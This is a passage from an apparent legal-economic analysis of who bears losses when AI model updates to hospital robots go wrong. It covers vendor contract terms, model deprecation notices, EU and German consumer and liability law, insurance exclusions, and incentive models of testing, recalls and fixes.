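- Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised on 11 December 2025. Spot is a four-legged inspection robot.
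- Tesla's *New Vehicle Limited Warranty* (2024) for North America, effective 8 July 2024.

A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Passages quoted by ConductAtlas contain the same exit right and exclusion of indirect losses, and the same cap appears in an automated summary.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Boston Dynamics | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on the service | Service matches its documentation | 12 months, material and workmanship | 4 years or 50,000 miles on most parts |
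| Liability cap | Last 12 months' fees | Last 12 months' fees | Last 12 months' payments or the product's price, whichever is greater | Vehicle's market value |
| Cap lifted for gross negligence? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Covers an injured person's claim against the customer? | No | No | Only if a defect was the sole cause | No |

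### Changing the service

OpenAI's contract allows it to update its services periodically. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to leave and must then give 30 days' notice. A robot company that needs two weeks to test the updated model would miss the five-day deadline. The right to leave also applies only when an update reduces functionality, so it may not help if the new model can do everything the old one could but steers robots closer to people.

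Anthropic can change its contract terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Boston Dynamics needs the customer's written agreement to amend its sale terms. Standard Bots, another American robot maker, can change a customer's rights on ten days' notice once the initial term or a renewal term ends. It treats a customer who doesn't cancel as having agreed. It also decides whether a release is a minor "Update", a major "Upgrade" or neither. A hospital's negotiated right to refuse upgrades would give it little protection if the vendor could call a new navigation model an update.

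Boston Dynamics' sale terms have no clause on software updates. Its *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Subscription* (2024), a separate contract for its cloud-based fleet software, lets the company update that software to fix serious bugs and vulnerabilities. A customer could argue that the company would have written a similar clause for the robot if it had wanted the same right. The company could answer that its licence covers any software it supplies.

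Large customers can get better terms. In a 2024 agreement for US federal buyers, OpenAI agreed that later material changes to its policies would bind the customer only with the customer's consent. That clause covers policies rather than models, but a hospital group buying robots for 30 sites could ask for a similar clause covering changes to the navigation model.

### Version pinning and retirement dates

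Version pinning means keeping a deployed system on a chosen version until the deployer agrees to change it. Customers of model providers can often do this by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but only until the provider retires it.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised ones. Preview models may get only two weeks, and OpenAI can retire any model faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*. Both companies make these promises in technical documentation, which may be harder to enforce than the contract. OpenAI's customers can argue that its promises are enforceable because OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation.

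The notice a vendor gives before retiring a model can be short for a machine that needs safety testing. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, lasted 14 months. If every model lasted that long, a robot that relied on them for ten years would need its model replaced eight times.

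Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail. Microsoft instead scheduled automatic upgrades for GPT-4o from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before it retired the standard version, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. If a hospital's robot stops safely when it loses its model, a failed request is less dangerous than an automatic upgrade, but the hospital can't use the robot. An automatic upgrade keeps the robot moving, possibly with a model that nobody has tried in that building.

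Pinning may not preserve a custom model either. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained further on their own data. It offers some customers dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, so a robot company might be able to pay for more time.

### Warranties and duties to install updates

Boston Dynamics warrants Spot against defects in "material and workmanship", a phrase that fits a cracked leg better than a faulty model. In *Bruce Martin Construction v. CTB* (2013), a US federal appeals court held that such a warranty did not cover a design defect. If a new model makes every robot turn corners too tightly, the vendor could call that a design defect and argue that the warranty doesn't cover it. The hospital could reply that Boston Dynamics includes software in its definition of the product, so the warranty must cover some software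 faults.

The warranty also runs for 12 months from delivery unless the customer buys a service plan, so an update in month 14 could break a robot that is no longer covered. Standard Bots extends its warranty for as long as the customer pays for support, which makes more sense for a machine that keeps changing.

Tesla's battery warranty excludes noticeable changes in performance caused by its software updates. Electrek links this exclusion to an update after which some owners suddenly lost range and sued. Tesla said the update protected the batteries. Ruffo (2020), in *Tesla Changes Warranty Terms To Shield Against Recent Issues*, criticised the company for shifting the cost to customers instead of fixing the problem.

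Tesla owners may also void their warranty if they don't install an update after being notified of it. This applies even to an update that reduces the car's range, a loss the warranty doesn't cover. In variant B, where the hospital postponed a safety update, a similar contract might let the vendor refuse to repair an unrelated motor fault in a robot. A fairer clause would exclude only damage that the missing update would have prevented.

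### Caps, service credits and indemnities

The exceptions to a liability cap can matter more than its amount. Boston Dynamics caps what it owes the customer, with exceptions for breaches of the ban on reverse engineering, the acceptable use rules and the software licence, which are mainly the customer's duties. The company says Spot is not intended for use near children or others who may not appreciate its hazards, except as the documentation provides. A hospital that used Spot in a visitors' corridor could therefore lose contractual protections while the company's liability remained capped.

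The Orbit contract offers service credits, which are discounts for periods when the service is unavailable. Suppose the hospital pays €12,000 a year for a similar service, which is unreachable for two days in a 90-day quarter. Availability falls to 97.8 per cent, which earns a credit of 10 per cent of the quarterly fee, or €300. The loss of use cost the hospital €25,000. If the service stayed online but sent the robots a faulty model, the hospital would get no credit, because the credits depend only on whether the hospital could connect.

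Model providers' indemnities mostly cover intellectual property claims. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the companies that had introduced this protection by the end of 2023. An intellectual property indemnity does not protect a hospital against an injured visitor's lawsuit.

OpenAI's customers must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their own applications, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. Suppose a robot company builds on an OpenAI model, and a change to the model contributes to the corridor accident. If OpenAI had to pay the visitor's €31,500, it could try to recover the full amount from the robot company, which would have to contest the claim against a much richer opponent. A court might reject OpenAI's claim, since many American courts require clear contract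 wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make customers responsible for the actions of its agents and state that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition.

### Audits and logs

The hospital will need evidence to prove a breach. OpenAI gives customers a copy of its latest independent audit once a year if they ask, and Anthropic offers similar reports online. These audits cover things like security controls, so they wouldn't show whether a new model makes a robot turn too tightly.

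Boston Dynamics may use the performance data that Spot records "in perpetuity", but its sale terms don't give the customer a matching right to the company's logs. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, partly fills this gap. It gives users of connected products, including businesses, access to the data their use generates, if that data is readily available to the company holding it. A hospital could request data on its robot's speed and position, but it would have a weaker claim to the vendor's test results, because those don't come from the hospital's use. Before signing, a customer is safest asking for terms that require the vendor to provide version histories and release notes, and to preserve logs after an accident.

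### How typical these terms are

*Contracts for Clouds* (Bradshaw, Millard and Walden, 2010) compared 31 standard contracts from 27 cloud providers and found that disclaimers and limits on liability were widespread. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012) drew on interviews with providers, customers and lawyers. Liability and the provider's right to change the service were among the terms that customers most often tried to negotiate. Both studies predate today's AI services, and the interviewees were not a random sample.

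ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* counts such exclusions on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 83 per cent. Software classified the clauses, and the sample mixes very different services, so this is weak evidence about contracts for AI-controlled machines. Evidence about privately negotiated robot contracts is even weaker, because companies rarely publish them. The hospital might have better terms than a published standard contract suggests, especially if it bought many robots.

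### What EU consumers can insist on

Consumers have rights that a hospital lacks. When a consumer buys a household robot with built-in navigation software, Article 7 of Directive 2019/771, on the sale of goods, requires the seller to ensure that the buyer is told about and receives the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the robot in conformity with the contract. This duty lasts as long as the consumer can reasonably expect if the software is supplied once, and at least two years if it is supplied continuously.

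The duty to provide updates falls on the seller, which may be a shop that can't write software. If the manufacturer fails to provide the update, the shop can seek compensation further up the supply chain. A consumer who doesn't install an update within a reasonable time loses only claims for faults caused solely by its absence, whereas Tesla can void a whole warranty. The consumer keeps even those claims if the seller didn't explain the consequences of not installing the update, or if the instructions caused the failure to install it.

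Directive 2019/770 has similar rules for digital content and services bought separately, such as a navigation app. Article 8 requires updates, and Article 19 allows other changes only if the contract gives a valid reason for them, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice. The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, compared with five business days for OpenAI's business customers.

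A trader can avoid the Article 19 exit right by letting the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost, as long as that version still conforms to the contract. The directive therefore gives app makers a reason to offer version pinning.

But Article 19 does not apply to software that comes as part of a physical product. The sale of goods directive covers that software instead, and it has no equivalent rule, so the robot's owner would have to argue that the update had made the robot fall short of the contract. This gap is strange because an unwanted change to a robot can hurt someone more easily than one to an app.

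### German control of standard terms

German law gives businesses some protection too. Under section 307 of the Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith. Section 309 forbids standard consumer terms that limit a company's liability for gross negligence or for negligent injury to life, body or health. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2007 that breaching these prohibitions also indicates that a term is unreasonable in a contract between businesses.

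Even for ordinary negligence, a company can't limit its liability for breaching an essential duty to less than the foreseeable damage typical of the contract. Supplying a navigation model that steers safely is surely such a duty. A cap of €12,000 would probably fail, because a collision that wrecks a €40,000 robot is foreseeable.

German courts remove a void cap rather than rewrite it to make it reasonable, and then apply the ordinary law, which has no cap. A vendor that breached the contract could then owe the full €73,000 unless it proved that it wasn't at fault. Vendors complain that they can't predict their exposure, and Germany's 2025 coalition agreement promised to relax the rules for contracts between large companies.

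A vendor can avoid the German rules on liability caps by negotiating the cap individually, though courts require more than giving the customer a chance to read and sign it. In a cross-border contract, the vendor can also choose another country's law. Anthropic's European business customers contract with its Irish company under Irish law, so a German hospital among them probably couldn't rely on the German rules.

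### American limits on disclaimers and caps

American law gives businesses more freedom. Under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller of goods can limit the buyer to repair or replacement. If that remedy fails of its essential purpose, for instance because the vendor never manages to repair the robot, the buyer can use the ordinary remedies. Boston Dynamics' terms state that its liability cap and its exclusion of indirect losses still apply in that case. Many courts judge such clauses separately from the failed remedy and enforce them unless they are unconscionable, which is hard for a business to prove.

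The rules on gross negligence vary by state. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company ignored signals from a burning skyscraper because a dispatcher had misunderstood an instruction. New York's highest court held that a contract can't exclude a company's liability for its own gross negligence or limit it to a nominal sum. A vendor might argue that a €12,000 cap is not nominal and so falls outside this rule.

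California's Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that companies can't cap damages for wilful injury, but can still limit liability for a pure breach of contract. A vendor that sends an update knowing it will damage the hospital's robots would have trouble enforcing its liability cap, while one that skipped a test would have a better chance of keeping it.

### The hospital's €73,000 claim

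Suppose the hospital proves that the faulty model was a breach of its contract. The hospital pays €12,000 a year in fees and bought the robot more than a year ago. In the table, the robot and the door are direct losses, and the €25,000 of lost use is an indirect loss.

| Contract | Hospital recovers at most | Hospital bears at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | €12,000 | €61,000 |
| Cap of the robot's €40,000 price, indirect losses excluded | €40,000 | €33,000 |
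| No cap, indirect losses excluded | €48,000 | €25,000 |
| Neither limit applies | €73,000 | €0 |

In the United States, the hospital could recover less in the third row. The Uniform Commercial Code classes damage to other property as a consequential loss, so an exclusion of such losses might also bar recovery for the €8,000 door. If the vendor's terms are like OpenAI's, neither limit applies if the hospital proves gross negligence. It might be able to prove this if the vendor had sent the model to every robot without testing it on any corners.

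Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive prevents these limits from binding the visitor, but the Directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any financial losses it causes.

But the contract can affect who ends up paying the visitor. If the visitor sues the vendor, the vendor pays the €31,500 and the hospital's loss remains €61,000. If the visitor successfully sues the hospital instead, the hospital may want the €31,500 back from the vendor. A cap on "any lawsuit, claim, warranty or indemnity", as in Boston Dynamics' terms, could cover that claim too. The hospital's total loss would then be €73,000 plus €31,500, minus €12,000, or €92,500. (The Directive's separate waiver for small software firms applies only between manufacturers.)

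The hospital could try to avoid the cap by taking over the visitor's claim, which the cap never limited. The vendor would answer that Article 15 protects injured people, not the vendor's business customers. The hospital's argument seems better, but its lawyers should arrange the transfer before it pays.

### Insurance and its gaps

Insurance can cover the losses that the contract leaves with the hospital, but they fall under different policies. Liability insurance would normally pay the visitor. Property insurance might pay for the door, but it often excludes faulty design, which could rule out a claim for the robot. Business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, so it wouldn't pay if a bad update just left the robots in their charging bays. Some cyber policies cover such a failure, generally after a waiting period of several hours.

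After the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix, which analyses cloud failures for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies had lost $5.4 billion and that cyber insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it.

Insurers worry about updates because one release can cause many claims at once. If the same model caused the €104,500 accident at each of 200 hospitals, the total would be €20.9 million. An insurer covering all 200 couldn't rely on good results at one hospital to offset an accident at another.

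Some insurers now exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. The broadest exclusion applies to injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. It defines generative AI roughly as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. A robot that runs on a language model may fall under this definition. It is less clear whether a navigation model that produces only movements does, and the hospital would have to argue the point after the accident. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for policies such as professional liability.

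These exclusions can also put a deployer in breach of contract. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), as revised in December 2025, require the customer to insure against injury and property damage involving the robot. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal and nobody notices, the hospital may be uninsured and in breach of its lease. The customer also bears most of the risk of damage to the robot itself, except for defects covered by the warranty.

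Vendors' insurance can have gaps too. Nicolas warns that Germany's new product liability law may expose businesses to risks their existing policies don't cover, and urges brokers to check those policies. The Directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, so one bad release could bankrupt a small, uninsured vendor.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy could suit a hospital worried about updates to its robots, if the hospital measured how they performed when it bought them. Otherwise, it would struggle to show that the new model was worse. Small deployers are the most likely to go without this cover, because they rarely have staff who can run the tests or negotiate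 the policy's wording.

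## What economic models predict about safety under each rule

The laws and contracts that divide a loss after an accident also affect how likely the accident is. A vendor that expects to pay for accidents caused by a bad navigation model has a reason to test the model before releasing it, and a hospital that expects to pay has a reason to try it on one robot before the rest. Economists study these incentives with small mathematical models, which leave out a lot but make it easier to see who has a reason to be careful.

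### Two firms that can each reduce the risk

Suppose each update has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs visitors €100,000, so the expected harm is €5,000. The vendor can test the update for €1,000, which cuts the chance by three percentage points and prevents €3,000 of expected harm. The hospital can stage the rollout for €500, which cuts the chance by one percentage point and prevents €1,000 of expected harm. Both precautions are worth their cost. If the vendor tests the update and the hospital stages the rollout, the total expected cost (precautions plus remaining harm) is €2,500.

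| Who is liable | Vendor tests? | Hospital stages rollout? | Chance of accident | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No | 5% | €5,000 |
| Only the hospital | No | Yes | 4% | €4,500 |
| Only the vendor, strictly | Yes | No | 2% | €3,000 |
| The vendor, but a careless hospital bears the loss | Yes | Yes | 1% | €2,500 |

If only the hospital is liable, the vendor has no reason to spend €1,000 on testing, because the hospital bears the loss. If only the vendor is liable, the hospital doesn't spend €500 on a staged rollout. In the last row, a hospital that skips the staged rollout faces an expected loss of at least €2,000, so it spends the €500. The vendor can then expect to pay for any accident, so it tests.

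Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared rules of this kind for injurers and victims. If the injurer always pays, a fully compensated victim has no financial reason to take care, and the usual remedy is to make careless victims bear their own loss. The same reasoning applies here, although the second party is a hospital rather than a victim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to AI supply chains and concludes that a firm not exposed to a loss will underinvest in preventing it.

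A negligence rule can also reach €2,500. If the vendor pays only when it failed to test, it tests, and the hospital stages the rollout because it bears the remaining loss. But the vendor no longer pays for accidents that happen despite its tests, which affects how many updates it sends. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, drivers who must pay for every accident consider how much they drive as well as how carefully.

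For example, an update might collect data worth €1,800 to the vendor and do nothing for the hospital. Its total expected cost is €2,500, so the vendor shouldn't send it. Under negligence, the vendor pays only €1,000 for the test, so it sends the update. Under the rule in the last row of the table, the update costs the vendor €2,000, including €1,000 of expected liability, so the vendor doesn't send it. But the vendor would still send an update worth €2,200, because it ignores the €500 cost to the hospital. Shavell's analysis implies that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives for both how much they do and how carefully they do it.

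The best rule in the table is also hard for courts to apply, because they must know what a careful hospital would have done. If a staged rollout prevented only €400 of harm, a court that found the hospital careless for skipping it would push hospitals to waste €100 per update. Shavell also assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that nobody minds risk, but a dispute over the visitor's €31,500 could easily use up much of that money.

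### Sharing the loss

Courts often divide a loss between firms. Suppose the hospital always bears a fixed share, however careful it was. It will stage the rollout only if its share of the €1,000 saving exceeds the €500 cost, so it must bear more than half the loss. The vendor will test only if its share of the €3,000 saving exceeds the €1,000 cost, so it must bear more than a third. Both firms therefore take care only if the hospital's share is between 50 and 67 per cent. If the staged rollout cost €800 instead, no fixed split would lead both firms to take care.

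Liability shares work better when they depend on carelessness. If the vendor pays the visitor but can recover 40 per cent from a careless hospital, a hospital that skips the staged rollout saves €500 but faces €800 in expected recourse claims. Any share above 25 per cent would be enough to make skipping the rollout a net loss for the hospital, provided a careful hospital owes nothing.

The vendor and the hospital may also disagree about the risk. In *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, Franzoni points out that under strict liability the injurer chooses how careful to be based on its own estimate of the risk, while under negligence the standard of care is based on the victim's. He finds negligence best when the injurer thinks harm more likely than the victim does. He favours strict liability, with damages above the actual loss, when the injurer is more optimistic than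 the victim. Optimism seems the more common problem when a vendor is about to release a new model, though its engineers may know of faults that nobody else has noticed.

### When a vendor withholds a fix

The vendor can also decide not to send an update at all. Suppose the robots already have a fault with a 5 per cent chance of causing €100,000 of harm. The vendor can make and test a fix for €1,000 that removes the fault, but the new software has a 2 per cent chance of causing a different, equally harmful accident.

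| | Send the fix | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix | €1,000 | €0 |
| Expected harm from the old fault | €0 | €5,000 |
| Expected harm from new faults | €2,000 | €0 |
| Total expected cost | €3,000 | €5,000 |
| Vendor's cost if liable only for new faults | €3,000 | €0 |
| Vendor's cost if liable for both | €3,000 | €5,000 |

The fix lowers the total expected cost by €2,000. But if the vendor is liable only for faults that its updates introduce, sending the fix costs it €3,000 and doing nothing costs it nothing. Liability could be limited this way under the factory-gate principle if the old danger arose after the sale and a court treated the update as a new product. Making the vendor liable for missing safety updates, as the EU Product Liability Directive in effect does, gives it a financial reason to send the fix.

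The correction can still fail if one kind of fault is easier to prove than the other. A visitor harmed by a new fault can compare the updated model with the previous one, but a visitor harmed by an old fault may have nothing to compare the model with. Suppose victims of new faults win 90 per cent of the time and victims of old faults only half the time. Sending the fix then costs the vendor €2,800 and withholding it costs €2,500, so the vendor withholds it. If both groups won half the time, sending the fix would cost €2,000 and the vendor would send it. For this decision, equal treatment of old and new faults can matter more than how strict the law is.

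If the old fault damages only the hospital's own property, the hospital could pay the vendor for the fix. The fix would save the hospital €5,000 and the vendor needs at least €3,000 to provide it, so a price between the two would benefit both. If the fault instead injures visitors and the hospital isn't liable to them, the hospital wouldn't save that money and would have no such reason to pay. Vendors also have reasons outside this model to send fixes, such as keeping their subscribers.

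### Investigating and admitting a fault

A vendor may only suspect a problem, perhaps from two near-miss reports, and must decide whether to investigate. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) models a manufacturer that privately learns its product may be harmful. The manufacturer can recall the product, keep selling it, or pay for research that reveals whether it is harmful.

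Suppose that keeping the robots in use is worth €20,000, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the suspicion is correct and they will cause €100,000 of harm. Without more information, they should stay in use, because the expected harm is only €10,000. An investigation would still be worth up to €8,000, because there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lead the vendor to withdraw the robots and avoid a net loss of €80,000. If the chance that the suspicion is correct were 30 per cent, the robots should be withdrawn unless an investigation cleared them. The investigation would then be worth up to €14,000, because it would have a 70 per cent chance of saving the €20,000 benefit.

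The vendor's own calculation is different because a recall looks like an admission of fault, and past victims who blamed bad luck or another cause may now sue. If a recall would bring €90,000 of extra claims over past injuries, the vendor compares €110,000 (those claims plus the lost €20,000) with €100,000 of future liability. It therefore keeps the robots in use even if it is sure they are dangerous. The investigation is then worthless to the vendor, because no result would change its decision.

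Ben-Shahar concludes that heavier liability can lead manufacturers to recall products less often and later, and to do less research. He mentions Merck, which withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and then faced thousands of lawsuits. His solutions would reduce liability, for instance by changing the rules of evidence. He assumes courts can't verify what the manufacturer knew, but they can do so more easily when a vendor must disclose its incident reports and test results.

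Unlike a drug company, a vendor can also fix the fault quietly in a software update and describe the release as "stability improvements". The robots become safer, but past victims may never learn why they were hurt, and hospitals have no reason to install the update quickly. The distortion may therefore produce vague release notes more often than missing fixes.

*Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examined courts that judge a design by information that emerged only after the sale. Ben-Shahar later described the paper as part of a literature in which such liability can undermine the goal of getting safer products to market and keeping them there. A manufacturer that could not have anticipated a danger could do little to avoid paying for it.

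This argument is much weaker when the vendor can still send updates. If researchers publish a test for cornering faults two years after the sale, the vendor can run the test and correct the model. Liability for failing to do so gives it a reason to act, which liability for accidents before the test existed does not, though the latter may make the vendor look harder for faults on its own.

### Updating too often or ending support

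Holding vendors liable for missing updates can also lead them to release too many. Suppose a fix would prevent €1,000 of expected harm from an old fault but introduce €400 of new risk. Releasing it costs the vendor €200, and the hospital spends €500 on a staged rollout. A vendor liable for all the harm gains €400 by releasing the fix, but the total expected cost rises by €100 once the hospital's spending is included. Including the fix in next month's release would be better, because the hospital would pay for one staged rollout instead of two. *Security Patch Management* models one vendor and one customer, and finds that losses are lowest when the vendor's schedule for releasing updates matches the customer's schedule for installing them.

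The vendor might instead stop supporting old robots. Suppose one robot brings in €2,500 a year in fees, while safety updates cost €1,000 and leave €2,000 of expected liability. The vendor loses €500 a year. If its liability ends with its support, it will stop updating the robot, and the expected harm will rise to €5,000 a year. The vendor saves €500, but the combined cost of updates and expected harm rises from €3,000 to €5,000.

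A higher fee could solve this, if the contract allows it and the hospital would rather pay than retire the robot. The law could also keep the vendor liable for robots it abandons. Leaving would then cost the vendor €5,000 a year in expected liability, so it would prefer to continue. The same calculation applies to a vendor that gives up control by destroying its update keys, and it supports the argument that courts should ask whether the robot was already unsafe when the vendor gave up control.

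Liability with no end date also has a drawback, because a vendor may avoid it by selling robots that can't receive updates at all. Buyers would pay less for such a robot if they bore the risk, but otherwise they might not notice the difference, and the visitor has no say in the purchase.

### Warning owners or buying the product back

Some faults can't be fixed with software. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, models a manufacturer that discovers a danger after the sale and can warn owners or offer to buy the product back. The model assumes that only owners can get hurt and that each values the product differently.

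In a simple version of the model, a household robot has €10,000 of expected harm, and its owners value keeping it at between €2,000 and €12,000, spread evenly. The 80 per cent who value it at less than €10,000 should stop using it. If the manufacturer is strictly liable, owners know they will receive full compensation for any harm, so they stop only if someone pays them to. The manufacturer minimises its costs by offering each owner €6,000 to stop. Forty per cent of owners accept, and another 40 per cent keep using a robot that does more harm than good. A higher offer would remove more robots, but the manufacturer would have to pay it to everyone who accepts, including those who would have accepted less.

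The manufacturer also makes too few offers. In this example it saves an average of €1,600 per owner, while the total gain is €2,400 per owner, because owners who accept usually receive more than the robot was worth to them. If contacting owners and organising the buyback cost €2,000 per owner, the manufacturer would not make the offers, even though the total gain would exceed the cost.

A duty to warn does better in Spier's model. The manufacturer avoids liability if it warns owners whenever the danger justifies the cost of a warning. Owners then bear their own losses, so they stop using the robot if it isn't worth the risk. But a court has to know how dangerous the product was, how much owners valued it and what the warning would have cost. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions" and regards strict liability as a possible second-best, since it only requires the court to observe the harm.

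Spier also finds that manufacturers invest most in safety before the sale if they have no liability, less under strict liability and least under a duty to warn. This is because buyers who expect no warning or compensation will pay more for a safe product. The duty to warn still has the best overall result. This ranking depends on whether buyers can see how safe the product is. If they can't, as with a navigation model, a duty to warn gives little incentive to build a safe product, and strict liability may work better.

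A warning to the hospital about its robots doesn't protect visitors unless the hospital has a reason to act on it, so the manufacturer shouldn't escape liability to visitors just by sending one. Reaching owners is also much cheaper for a connected robot than for an unconnected product. Spier describes how the retailer Williams-Sonoma recovered all but two of nearly 1,000 dangerous gas grills in 2000, after tracing buyers through credit card records and offering a full refund and a $50 gift certificate. BernzOMatic offered $250 for heaters it had sold for $35, but some 7,000 of the 40,000 remained in use.

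### Security updates that nobody installs

Security needs its own models partly because an unpatched computer can endanger other people's computers. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: the vendor pays for losses from attacks, covers customers' patching costs, or meets a government security standard. Not all customers install patches, because testing and installing them costs money.

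The results depend on how common zero-day attacks are, in which attackers use a weakness before the vendor has released a patch. If such attacks are rare, a government standard can be best. If they are common and patches are fairly cheap to install, having the vendor pay part of the installation cost is better. Liability for losses does poorly in most cases, although it can increase security and overall welfare when zero-day attacks are rare and the vendor has time to improve its software.

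August, in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that a liable vendor tends to raise its price. Fewer people then use the software, which limits the vendor's exposure but leaves some customers without a useful product. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011) finds that the effectiveness of liability depends heavily on how customers' losses differ, whereas patches help as long as they are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to make.

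August suggests that vendors could offer a discount to customers who agree to install patches properly. In the hospital example, a strictly liable vendor could take €600 off the bill of any hospital that stages its rollouts. The hospital gains €100. The vendor's expected liability falls by €1,000, so it gains €400 after the discount.

August and Tunca's argument against liability for losses is stronger for a security flaw that lets attackers move from one hospital's robots to another's than for a robot that turns corners too tightly, which endangers only the people near it.

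### Assigning liability by the source of the problem

Liability could also depend on how a system changes and where the problem comes from. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes the following matrix, in which the developer corresponds to the vendor.

| Source of the data problem | System deployed once | System continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
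| Outside events (exogenous) | Developer | Developer |
| People's strategic behaviour (endogenous) | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the car park operator should bear the loss. A chatbot changes constantly and learns from its users, so the developer and the deployer should be jointly liable if users feed it misleading data.

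The hospital's robots belong in the right-hand column. If manufacturers start making beds in a shape that the navigation model doesn't recognise, the vendor is liable. If porters cover the robots' sensors to speed up deliveries, and the vendor retrains its model on the resulting data, both are liable. A hospital that rearranges its own corridor is harder to classify, because the change is external to the vendor but not to the hospital.

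The matrix is a proposal, not a mathematical model, and it doesn't always give the best result in the accident example. If the vendor alone is liable for outside events, the hospital has no reason to stage its rollouts, and the total is €3,000 instead of €2,500. Joint liability improves on this only if the hospital's final share is large enough or depends on how careless it was. The matrix is more useful for deciding who should repair the system. Kretschmer and colleagues argue that the firm in contact with users often lacks the knowledge or technical ability to correct a model, so developers should not be able to pass the duty to correct it on to deployers by contract.

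### Whether contracts can undo the rule

One objection is that the vendor and the hospital can reach the best result by making deals, whatever the law is. If only the hospital is liable, the vendor's test is worth €3,000 to the hospital and costs the vendor €1,000. The hospital could pay the vendor €2,000 to run it, and each would be €1,000 better off. With enough deals like this, every liability rule that puts the loss on one of them would lead to a total of €2,500.

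The hospital would need to check that the vendor had run the test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes AI supply chains in which no firm understands the whole system and users, who know best how they will use it, may be unaware of weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Many hospitals may also use the same model, and each would prefer that the others pay for a test that benefits them all.

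*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which a company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, but the provider is not liable and its reputation doesn't suffer.

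The provider still invests in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because it spends the money before it negotiates its fee and then receives only part of the benefit. In the hospital example, a vendor that received 30 per cent of the test's €3,000 value would get €900 for a test that cost €1,000, so it would not test. Tsoy finds similar results when the provider is liable, presumably because the fee adjusts. The firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer product helps them compete with one another.

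Regulation could set a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a single provider and a single firm. According to Tsoy, a weak safety rule in that model can lower investment. This does not happen in Tsoy's own model, and he attributes the difference to how his model treats competition, bargaining and the cost of safety. Minimum standards increase safety in his model, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The disagreement is a good reason not to base policy on either model alone. Tsoy also considers only minor errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

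*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a vendor that charges two competing firms separately for customising a model and for using it. Such a vendor can pass on a new cost through either price, so making it liable by law doesn't ensure that the cost comes out of its profits. It can still have an incentive to test, because once its prices are set, avoiding accidents saves it money.

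Contract terms can also weaken the vendor's incentive to test. Suppose the €100,000 is the hospital's own loss and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €12,000. Testing then reduces the vendor's expected liability by only €360, so it won't spend €1,000 on testing. The cap would have to exceed about €33,300 for testing to save the vendor money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which can make risk management less effective when users lack practical control.

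A well-informed customer might refuse such a cap or demand a lower price. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) models sophisticated customers who will pay more for products that malfunction less. It finds that the firm still disclaims liability and invests too little in safety if the customers who have the most accidents also gain the most from the product, even after subtracting the harm. The firm sets its terms to attract customers who are unsure whether to buy. These customers use the product less and have fewer accidents, so they won't pay much for safety, while a hospital that runs its robots all day buys them anyway.

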